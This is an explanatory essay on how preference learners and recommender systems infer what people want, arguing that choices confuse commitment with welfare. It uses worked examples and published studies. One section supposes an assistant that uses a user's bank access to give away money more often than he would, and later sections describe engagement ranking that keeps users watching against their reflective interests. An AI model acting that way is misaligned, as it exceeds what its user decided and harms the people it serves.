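Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, takes a record of what people did in each situation and searches for rewards that would make their behaviour close to the best available. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application they know of. It used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations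 improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

Other programs learn from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A "reward model" learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the model scores highly.

Both methods need a rule that connects what people value with what they choose. People don't always pick the option they value most, so the usual rule is that better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, write it as

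*P*(*c*) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of *c*)

where *P*(*c*) is the probability of choosing option *c* and β is the precision of the person's choices. When β is 0, people choose at random. As β grows, they come closer to always choosing the best option. At a precision of 1, each extra unit of utility multiplies the odds of choosing an option by about 2.7.

### Giving four times out of five

Suppose a hospital writes to Omar every month, and he gives $20 rather than keeping it 80% of the time. At a precision of 1, the difference in utility between giving and keeping is the logarithm of the odds:

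ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The program concludes that giving is worth 1.39 more to Omar than keeping the money. But suppose his utility is the sum of his own welfare and his commitment to helping the hospital. Then these two accounts of Omar fit his choices equally well:

| | Change in welfare from giving | Commitment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar gains by giving | +1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Omar loses by giving | −1 | 2.39 | 1.39 |

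More letters from the hospital would not help the program decide between the two accounts. If it initially assigns them equal probability, the probabilities will still be equal after a thousand letters, because both accounts predict a gift 80% of the time.

It could learn something by asking him. Suppose Omar would say "I'd have been better off keeping the money" 90% of the time if that were true, and 20% of the time if it weren't. If he says it, the probability that he loses by giving rises from 50% to

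(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%

People misreport their welfare, so this doesn't settle the matter, but one unreliable answer has told the program more than a thousand gifts.

The size of the estimate is misleading too. If Omar's sense of duty grew stronger and he gave 99% of the time, the program would raise its estimate from 1.39 to ln 99, or about 4.60. For someone like Asha, who never refuses, no finite estimate is high enough to fit perfectly. A program that treats these estimates as welfare will therefore rate the most dutiful people as gaining the most from giving.

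Researchers have long known that behaviour doesn't determine even the total. Rawat and Rust explain that choices reveal only differences in value between options, and that when actions have later consequences, many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour. Economists often address this by assuming they know the reward for one action in each situation. Watching someone in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences can also determine the rewards up to a constant. But these remedies recover only Omar's total, which is 1.39 in both rows of the table. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes the related point that inverse reinforcement learning elicits people's preferences, not the more basic evaluations of experience that helped produce them.

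Some commitments are difficult to represent as rewards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a standard reward function adds up a score for each moment, so it can't easily represent a desire to keep a promise unless the description of each moment includes the promise. If a program's records of Jill's dinner list only wine and water, the program has to attribute her choice to a taste for water.

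### Errors and sacrifices

Preference learners also have to allow for mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't show a program how to do this. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Even an observer who knows what she would do in every situation can attribute any wants to her, given a suitable planner. For example, Asha's payments fit all of these descriptions:

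- She values paying most, and she chooses what she values most.
- She values the holiday most, and she always chooses what she values least.
- She values nothing, and she pays out of a routine that has no connection to her values.

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here, because descriptions like the last one are simpler than a realistic account of a person, and reversing both the wants and the planner adds almost no complexity. Programmers therefore have to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", and no observation of behaviour can supply them.

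Asha's case is different because she makes no error. If a programmer builds in the correct assumption that she chooses what she values most, only the first description remains. That description is true, but the program still can't determine whether she values paying because it is good for her. If the programmer instead assumes that people want only their own welfare, and Asha's mood ratings show that she is happier on holiday, the program will classify her payment as a bias. It might then steer her towards the beach, like the bank that hid its donation button.

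People often agree about who is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope to find usable assumptions in that agreement. People also often agree about who is making a sacrifice, so a programmer could build in some of Hausman's platitudes, such as that illness makes people worse off. The program would then have some information about welfare that it hadn't inferred from choices.

Much of the newer work still concentrates on error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study users who misperceive the results of their choices. Imagine a slot machine that wins half the time, and a player who mistakes a fifth of his losses for wins. He will play exactly like a clear-sighted player whose machine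 wins

0.5 + (0.2 × 0.5) = 60%

of the time. A program that sees only which machines people play can't do better than guess which kind of player he is.

Biechy and colleagues prove that a program can detect a strong enough confirmation bias by intervening. If the program makes a machine lose many times in a row, a clear-sighted player will give up on it, but a player with the bias will explain away the losses and keep playing. This method doesn't work for every bias, and it wouldn't reveal Asha's commitment, because she sees the results of her choices clearly.

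We could learn a little more about Asha from a different intervention, in which another donor offers to pay for the stranger's surgery. If she gladly accepts and goes on holiday, she was probably not paying for the pleasure of giving. But she might accept whether she had been acting from sympathy or from duty, since the offer would end her worry if she felt sympathy and her obligation if she felt duty.

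### Estimating concern for others

Some models try to separate what people want for themselves from what they want for others. Designers of self-driving cars have a practical reason to do this, because a car joining a motorway needs to predict whether the driver behind will make room. They have borrowed a measure from psychology called social value orientation, which describes how much someone values other people's outcomes relative to their own. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) gives the formula

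total utility = cos(φ) × own utility + sin(φ) × other's utility

where φ is an angle. At 0° people care only about themselves, at 45° they care equally about both, and at 90° they care only about the other person.

Suppose that making room costs a driver 2 seconds and saves the other driver 5. She will make room if

−2 cos(φ) + 5 sin(φ) > 0

which is true for any angle between about 22° and 90°. Seeing her do it once tells the car that she is in that range, and seeing her in other situations could narrow it down. *RACE-SM* (2024), which uses the measure to train cars to merge, notes that Schwarting and colleagues had already used it to estimate what human drivers intend to do.

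This is an improvement on a single utility number, because the model still records the 2 seconds that a considerate driver loses. But the car's designers assumed that losing time is bad for her, and they needed that assumption to work out her angle, so the car didn't learn it from her behaviour. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) similarly starts with a personal reward for each driver, then adds a type: altruistic, prosocial, egoistic or competitive. A driver who makes room only because she thinks the rules require it would look prosocial, since these models have no separate term for duty. This matters little when the car only has to merge, but it would matter to anyone who used the same model to decide what was good for her.

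The formula may also be too simple. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) compared 526 utility functions using the choices of 73 people, who each played 60 small dictator games. Each game offered two fixed divisions between the chooser and another player, and the payoffs varied independently, so helping the other player didn't always reduce inequality. The standard form of social value orientation ranked 273rd. The best function had separate terms for the chooser's payoff, the other player's payoff, being behind and being ahead.

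This design can distinguish generosity from a dislike of inequality, but not sympathy from commitment. Stanley and colleagues set aside social norms and self-image, so if someone gave because she thought she should, they would estimate a higher weight on the other player's payoff. They also found that 11% of choosers put a negative weight on their own payoff, which they describe as masochistic or self-sacrificing. This doesn't measure commitment either, because taken literally it means that the person would rather receive 1 than 5 even if nobody else were affected, whereas Asha would be happy to have more money.

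Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two parts by watching the same agents in different groups. For two agents, their model says that

total reward = own reward + λ × partner's reward

where λ is the agent's altruism. Consider a simplified case in which Rosa helps a partner who gains 4, and her total reward for helping is 3. She may get 1 from the task itself and have an altruism of 0.5, or she may get 3 from the task and have no altruism. If she moves to a partner who gains nothing from her help, her total will be 1 on the first account and 3 on the second, so her behaviour can show which is right.

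Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing people in enough suitably different groups determines each person's altruism exactly and their own rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that people know one another's rewards and care equally about everyone they work with. It also assumes that only their own rewards and their altruism affect their choices.

Duty violates this last assumption. Suppose Rosa dislikes helping, which costs her 1, but she thinks she owes help to any partner, and this duty has a weight of 4. Her total is 3 with both partners:

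−1 + 4 = 3

The method would infer that Rosa gets 3 from the task itself and isn't altruistic, so it would record her duty as enjoyment. If she thought she owed more to people who needed more help, it would count some of her duty as altruism instead. Sympathy causes a different error. The pleasure she takes in a partner's success is part of her own welfare, but the model counts it as altruism.

### How an assistant could fail people who act from commitment

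If a personal assistant program mistook Omar's 1.39 for a measure of his welfare, it would probably fail in several ways, although none of the studies described above shows these failures happening to real users.

The assistant would propose further sacrifices as benefits. It might recommend another charity like the hospital to Omar as something that would make his life better. If he really loses 1 unit of welfare each time he gives, every successful recommendation makes him worse off. His response could also increase the error. If he feels obliged to answer the new appeals and now gives 90% of the time, the estimate rises to ln 9, or about 2.20. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that people's preferences are partly constructed through interaction, so checking whether a system satisfies expressed preferences can't distinguish one that respects people's agency from one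 that shapes what they want.

With access to Omar's bank account, the assistant could make the sacrifice on his behalf, and it would give more often than he does. The choice rule treats the 20% of letters he ignores as noise, so a program that always picks the higher-scoring option would answer every letter. Over ten months, Omar would lose 8 units of welfare through his own choices, but 10 through the assistant's. Perhaps he ignored two letters because he had just paid for a new boiler. He might also mind that the decision to give wasn't his, and because of the non-comparability problem, his past choices couldn't show how much he would mind.

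An assistant that serves several people could give less to those who habitually yield. Suppose Meena leaves the last piece of fish for Ravi 80% of the time, and Ravi takes it 80% of the time when it is his turn to choose. The assistant estimates that the fish is worth −1.39 to her and +1.39 to him, so it always serves the fish to Ravi. But Meena is underfed, and the fish might improve her welfare by 3 and his by only 1. Counting her concern for Ravi as well as his own benefit would count his benefit twice, and here the assistant has also treated a benefit to her as a harm. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) warns that a system guided by adaptive preferences could reflect entrenched discrimination.

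The closest evidence comes from a simulation by Villin and Dimitrakakis. Three simulated chefs worked in pairs in a small kitchen, and each was slightly inclined to get in the others' way. Programs learned from recordings of the chefs, and each then replaced one chef in a pair and was set to help the other. A program using an earlier method learned from a single pair and couldn't properly separate the chefs' own goals from how inclined they were to help or hinder each other. When the researchers set that program to be more altruistic, its partner did no better, and sometimes did worse. A program using the new method learned from all three pairs and helped almost as well as one given the chefs' true rewards.

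The simulation shows that a program designed to help someone can fail because it confuses that individual's own interests with their attitude to others. It doesn't demonstrate any of the failures derived above, because its chefs were mildly hostile, not self-sacrificing.

### Does an assistant need to know what is good for people?

A designer could reply that an assistant should serve what people value and does not need to infer their welfare. Asha wants to pay for the surgery. A good human assistant would make the payment without first asking whether she would be happier taking a holiday, and would not move the money back into her holiday fund. On this view, Omar's 1.39 is useful as a prediction of what he wants done, and the designer never has to divide it into welfare and commitment.

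The reply depends on what "preference" means. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) lists Stuart Russell among those who want to align AI with human preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite his 2019 work as an example of targeting self-regarding preferences, meaning people's judgements about what would be best for themselves. They also report that he recognises antisocial preferences, which are about other people, as a difficulty. If a machine has to deal with Ann's wish that Ben should suffer, it presumably has to deal with Asha's wish that a stranger should recover too. A machine that served all her preferences would pay for the surgery, but if it served only her self-regarding ones, it would book the holiday.

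Gabriel makes the options clearer by distinguishing six things that an AI system could align with. Applied to Asha's $500, they lead to different results:

| What the assistant follows | What it does with the $500 |
|---|---|
| Her instructions | Pays if she tells it to, exactly as she words it |
| Her expressed intentions | Pays, and makes sure the money reaches the right patient |
| Her revealed preferences | Pays if her past behaviour suggests she would |
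| Her informed preferences | Pays, because she would still want to if she knew all the facts |
| Her interests or wellbeing | Keeps the money for her holiday |
| Moral values | Pays if it judges that she ought to |

Gabriel objects that revealed preferences can harm the people who hold them, even if those people are informed and rational. Aligning AI with people's interests avoids that problem, but he points out that something can be in a person's interest without being what they ought to do. He prefers to align AI with moral principles that people can endorse despite their different beliefs, partly because principles can combine respect for people's instructions with limits on harm. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) criticizes his definition of values as too vague to put into practice.

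Gabriel also suggests, as a rough condition for acceptable AI, that it should not harm human interests. If a designer applied this only to the user's interests, the assistant would have to refuse to make Asha's payment. The condition is more sensible if it includes the stranger's interests, but then the assistant has to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, and it needs some estimate of each.

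Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target altogether. They want a general-purpose assistant to meet standards for good assistants, which society would have to work out. Such an assistant would remain uncertain about what its user values, respect the values behind a request, and help with hard choices without trying to optimise the user's life. It would also consider other people and might refuse to help harm them. This suits Asha well, because the assistant could tell her what the surgery and the holiday cost and then do as she decides.

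They also distinguish "welfare preferences", which roughly match the ranking by expected advantage, from "all-things-considered preferences", which roughly match Hausman's total ranking. An answer to a training question may express either of these or something narrower. In their example, developers ask users whether they would personally enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but this doesn't show that they think such a chatbot would be good overall. With Omar the risk is the reverse, since asking which option he would choose doesn't show which would benefit him. Learning from comparisons does have an advantage over watching what he does, because developers who want to know about his welfare can ask about it directly.

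The reply seems right, then, for carrying out Asha's decisions, but not for every task, because people sometimes ask for help with their own welfare. If Asha says she is exhausted and asks for a weekend that would do her good, an assistant that relies on her past choices may sign her up for a volunteer shift. The program that serves Meena's household also has to consider welfare, because it decides who gets the fish, and following Meena's values would leave her hungry. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the question of whose preferences, goals or wellbeing such systems should serve, and a program can't answer it by predicting more accurately who will give way.

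A more careful assistant would estimate what people want done separately from what is good for them. It would freely use their choices to estimate what they want, but to estimate what is good for them it would rely more on what they say, their health and ordinary knowledge of what people need. It could pay for the stranger's surgery when Asha asks, record the payment as a probable loss to her welfare, and suggest a few days by the sea when she asks for a rest.

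## Recommender systems and the gap between use and benefit

Most people who train a preference learner do so without thinking about it, by scrolling through videos or shopping online. A recommender system, the program that decides which items each person sees, learns from what they do. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes the recommender on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has over 400 million daily users. When someone opens the app, the recommender narrows billions of videos to several million candidates. It uses a numerical profile of her past behaviour to predict what she would do with each one, such as how long she would watch it and whether she would share it. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, which the platform sets to suit its business goals, adds up the results for each video, and sends her the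 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores.

Suppose each minute of viewing has a weight of 1 and a share has a weight of 10. The recommender expects a user to watch a cooking video for 0.6 minutes, with a 1% chance of sharing it, and a political rant for 0.4 minutes, with a 5% chance of sharing it. The scores are

cooking video: (0.6 × 1) + (0.01 × 10) = 0.7

political rant: (0.4 × 1) + (0.05 × 10) = 0.9

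so she gets the rant. This may be an excellent forecast of her behaviour, but nothing in the sum is about whether the rant will do her any good. People at the company add that assumption when they give sharing a high weight because they think users share what they value. They also add it when they test two rankings on different users and conclude that the one with more viewing serves users better.

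### Why a longer visit may be a worse one

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this approach, known as engagement-based ranking, to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may want more chips, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives each user two sets of preferences. An impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and when an item hooks it, the user continues to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, a considered self decides whether to stay. They treat the considered self's preferences as the user's actual ones. They also assume that the platform wants only to make users better off but can observe only how long they stay, so any harm in the model comes from misreading users.

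Let *v* be the average value of an item to the considered self while she is still interested, and *W* the value of what she could do with the time instead. After each item, she is still interested with probability *q*. Each item hooks her impulsive self with probability *p*. She is interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and her impulsive self then keeps her there for another *p*/(1 − *p*), during which she gains nothing and loses *W* each time. So

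items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *v* is 3 and *W* is 1, different kinds of content have these effects:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interests her for longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

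A platform that sees visits grow from two items to five can't tell whether its users' utility has risen to 10 or fallen to 1. If it keeps making its content harder to put down, visits get longer until *p* reaches 0.8. Beyond that point, a user expects visiting to leave her worse off, so she stays away. This could explain why some of the heaviest users of an app suddenly delete it.

Visits can also get longer for reasons unrelated to impulse, as when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos to someone who needed a single short video.

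Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways for a platform to find out which kind of content it has. It could ask users how long they had meant to stay, check whether fewer people are visiting even as visits get longer, or insert prompts to take a break. Users who were only hooked will often leave at the prompt, while those who are still interested will carry on. All these methods are meant to detect a conflict between what users do and what they want on reflection.

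### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found such a conflict on Twitter. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data service to get the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

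Users rated the tweets selected by engagement ranking slightly higher overall than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). But they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were 0.75 standard deviations angrier. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than when tweets appeared newest first. Given these ratings, the extra time is not evidence that people were getting political tweets they wanted.

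Milli and colleagues also ranked the roughly 20 tweets by how much each user had said they wanted them. The top ten made readers happier, and less angry, sad and anxious, than the ten from the engagement ranking. These top ten also included fewer tweets from the other political side, so ranking by stated wants might show people mostly tweets from those they agree with. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and a platform has far more than 20 tweets to choose from.

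The emotional results are also weak evidence about commitment. If users had mostly wanted tweets out of duty, to keep up with wars and injustices that distress them, ranking by stated wants should have made them sadder. It made them less sad, so duty was probably not their main reason. Duty could still matter a great deal to a few users, which an average would not show.

### A sleep reminder that kept people up

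Luo and colleagues studied the Chinese platform's campaign to get people to use it less at night. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the recommender raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users, until each user had received one.

In a sample of 200,000 users, half of them from that 10%, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content to measure how much they would watch. These users' responses to the reminders supplied the missing data, and the recommender then showed them more videos of that kind.

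Luo and colleagues describe this as a better match between content and users' preferences, and the recommender did get better at predicting what people would watch. But the platform had publicly presented late-night viewing as unhealthy, and by that standard the campaign made things worse. The study's main outcomes measure use, so they can't show whether the people still watching at 3 a.m. were glad to be watching.

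### When purchases and trips are better evidence

Evidence from online shopping is more favourable to recommenders. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) used data from a large randomised experiment at an online retailer, which compared personalised rankings with a single bestseller list shown to everyone. Customers with personalised rankings searched and bought more. The paper also estimated a model of how customers search and used it to infer what the retailer's algorithm was optimising. The algorithm gave some weight to profit, but personalisation still substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what purchases are worth to buyers and what they pay.

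Someone who buys a lamp usually wants it for herself, so consumer surplus is a reasonable measure of her benefit. It works less well for purchases made on principle. Heymann, Vasile and Rohde (2022), in *Welfare-Optimized Recommender Systems*, propose a recommender that maximises the combined welfare of buyers and sellers, and they define a buyer's benefit as the most she would pay minus the price. Suppose Ines would pay up to $35 for a blanket, and up to $60 for an equally warm one whose weavers earn a decent wage. If the blankets cost $30 and $50, her benefit on this definition is

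ordinary blanket: 35 − 30 = $5

fair-wage blanket: 60 − 50 = $10

But if she would pay the extra $25 only because she thinks she owes it to the weavers, the second blanket is worth $35 to her in warmth and costs her $50, so she loses $15 by buying it. A shop could still reasonably recommend it, since it is the one she wants and the weavers gain.

People can also use a product more than it benefits them because everyone else uses it. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues tested this in experiments with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. Judged by the standard measure, how much people would need to be paid to give up a product, the students benefited from both platforms. That result changed when the researchers accounted for the harm of being left out, and many active users would have preferred the platforms not to exist. For example, a student might want $40 to leave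 on her own, because she would miss what her friends were saying, but be willing to pay $15 for everyone, including her, to leave. This resembles the non-comparability problem, because her choice to stay while everyone else stays doesn't show whether the platform makes her life better.

People may also misjudge what they will enjoy. In the simulations in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019), people learn how much they like a film only by watching it, and what they learn applies mostly to similar films. They therefore tend to stick to one kind of film even without a recommender. The paper proposes judging a recommendation by how much better off it leaves someone than the choice they would have made without it.

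Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply a similar standard to outings, where a bad suggestion also wastes the journey. One version of their recommender suggests a place only if the user is likely enough to enjoy it more than the trip costs her in time and money. Another suggests it only if she is unlikely to miss out on something much better. They tested both on 250 simulated travellers in a simulated city:

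| Recommender | Worse off than choosing alone | Better off than choosing alone | Average utility of a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.7% | 43.8% | 0.089 |
| Requires a 60% chance of a net benefit | 32.2% | 51.0% | 0.231 |
| Limits expected regret | 31.3% | 51.8% | 0.242 |
| Knows everyone's preferences | 27.8% | 53.4% | 0.377 |

The cautious recommenders often made no suggestion, and their users were better off as a result. Uğurel and Yabe could calculate these figures because they had set the travellers' utilities themselves, whereas a real app would have to estimate them from feedback. Their travellers also choose only among leisure activities, such as cafés, museums and parks, so the simulation can't show what the recommender would do for someone who spends an evening visiting a difficult relative in hospital because she thinks she ought to.

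### Why a remedy for temptation doesn't work for duty

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, design a recommender to help people resist temptation. One of them once ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later.

In their model, every item has an "enrichment" value, which is whatever the user genuinely wants to optimise, and a "temptation" value, which is its immediate pull. People choose by a weighted average of the two. They rate items the same way, but with more weight on enrichment because they have had time to reflect. The recommender estimates both values from choices and ratings together, then shows the item that will lead to the most enrichment, given what the user might do instead. Adding a tempting item to the list can harm the user in this model, because she may pick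 it over something she would value more.

In simulations, this method beat ranking by clicks and ranking by ratings. Some of the simulations used real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but the researchers had to simulate the clicks, and they assumed that temptation had not affected the ratings. So there is not yet evidence that the method helps real people resist temptation.

Even if it does, it could make Ines worse off. Every evening she means to read reports about a famine, because she thinks that people who live in comfort should not look away. The reports upset her and she sleeps badly afterwards. She thinks a comedy would give her a better evening, and sometimes she gives in and watches one. Suppose the values are

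| | Enrichment | Temptation | Effect on her welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine report | 8 | 0 | −2 |
| Comedy | 2 | 6 | +1 |

and that she gives enrichment a weight of 0.25 when she chooses and 0.75 when she rates. Her choices then depend on

famine report: (0.25 × 8) + (0.75 × 0) = 2

comedy: (0.25 × 2) + (0.75 × 6) = 5

and her ratings on

famine report: (0.75 × 8) + (0.25 × 0) = 6

comedy: (0.75 × 2) + (0.25 × 6) = 3

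If the comedy and the famine report are both on the list, she watches the comedy but rates the report higher. The recommender correctly classifies the comedy as a temptation and stops showing it. She then reads the report, as long as nothing outside the app appeals to her more. She is now doing what she thinks she should, but her welfare is −2 instead of +1. The recommender cannot detect this, because her welfare affects neither her choices nor her ratings.

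The definition of enrichment causes the trouble, because what people genuinely wish to optimise may not be their own good. Kleinberg and colleagues' model has the same limitation. Ines's considered self wants to read the reports, so an evening spent on them counts as high utility. She would pass every check they suggest, because she stays as long as she meant to, carries on after a prompt to take a break, and comes back the next day. Reflection would not expose the problem, because Ines, unlike someone who gives in to temptation, approves of her choice even though she never thought it was good for her.

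This is no reason to hide famine reports from her. A platform that helps her read them is doing what she wants, and it makes a mistake only if it counts her reading as a gain in her wellbeing.

The recommender could still lead her to give up more than she intended. Suppose she had planned to read two reports a night, but feels she can't scroll past one once it is in front of her. The recommender will treat her reading as interest and show her more, and she may end up reading ten. A collector at the door can similarly get money from someone who would not have gone looking for a charity.

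### Telling the two apart in user data

Nearly all of this evidence concerns temptation, mistaken beliefs or ordinary enjoyment. Milli and colleagues asked users what they wanted and how tweets made them feel, but not whether they felt they ought to read them. None of the other studies distinguishes people who use a platform on principle from people who use it because they like it, so they give no estimate of how many users resemble Ines.

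Platforms could collect signals that would help distinguish Ines, on the nights when she reads the reports, from Leo, who watches celebrity clips until 3 a.m. and wishes he didn't.

| Signal | Leo | Ines |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and viewing time | High | High |
| "Do you want to see more like this?" | No | Yes |
| "Was this time well spent?" | No | Yes |
| Mood afterwards | Low | Low |
| Reason given | "I couldn't stop" | "I shouldn't look away" |

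Clicks and viewing time measure what holds people's attention, which is the same for Leo and Ines. Asking them what they want to see identifies Leo's problem but groups Ines with someone who loves every minute. Asking later how satisfied they are gives answers that depend on the wording. If asked "Was this time well spent?", Ines may say whether she approves of what she did, much as answers to survey questions about satisfaction can reflect more than happiness.

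Her mood is better evidence of how much the reports harm her, but it is not conclusive either. Someone may cry at a sad film and still be very glad she saw it. A philosopher who counts knowledge as an objective good might also say that Ines gains something from understanding the famine, however badly she sleeps.

Only the reason Ines gives for reading the report is direct evidence that she read it out of duty. But people may give reasons that flatter them, and someone who enjoys political arguments may call following them a civic duty. Even an honest reason explains only why Ines read the report, not how it affected her. A platform would have to ask about both, for instance by adding a second question for a small sample of users: "Leaving aside what you feel you ought to follow, would your evening have been better without this?"

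An experiment could check what people say about why they follow distressing news. Researchers could recruit volunteers who say they follow it out of duty, randomly choose some to receive fewer such reports for a month, and compare their sleep and mood with those of the other volunteers. They could also track whether the volunteers who received fewer reports looked for them elsewhere. If those volunteers slept better but searched for the reports anyway, their use of the platform would be strong evidence of what they cared about but not of what was good for them.
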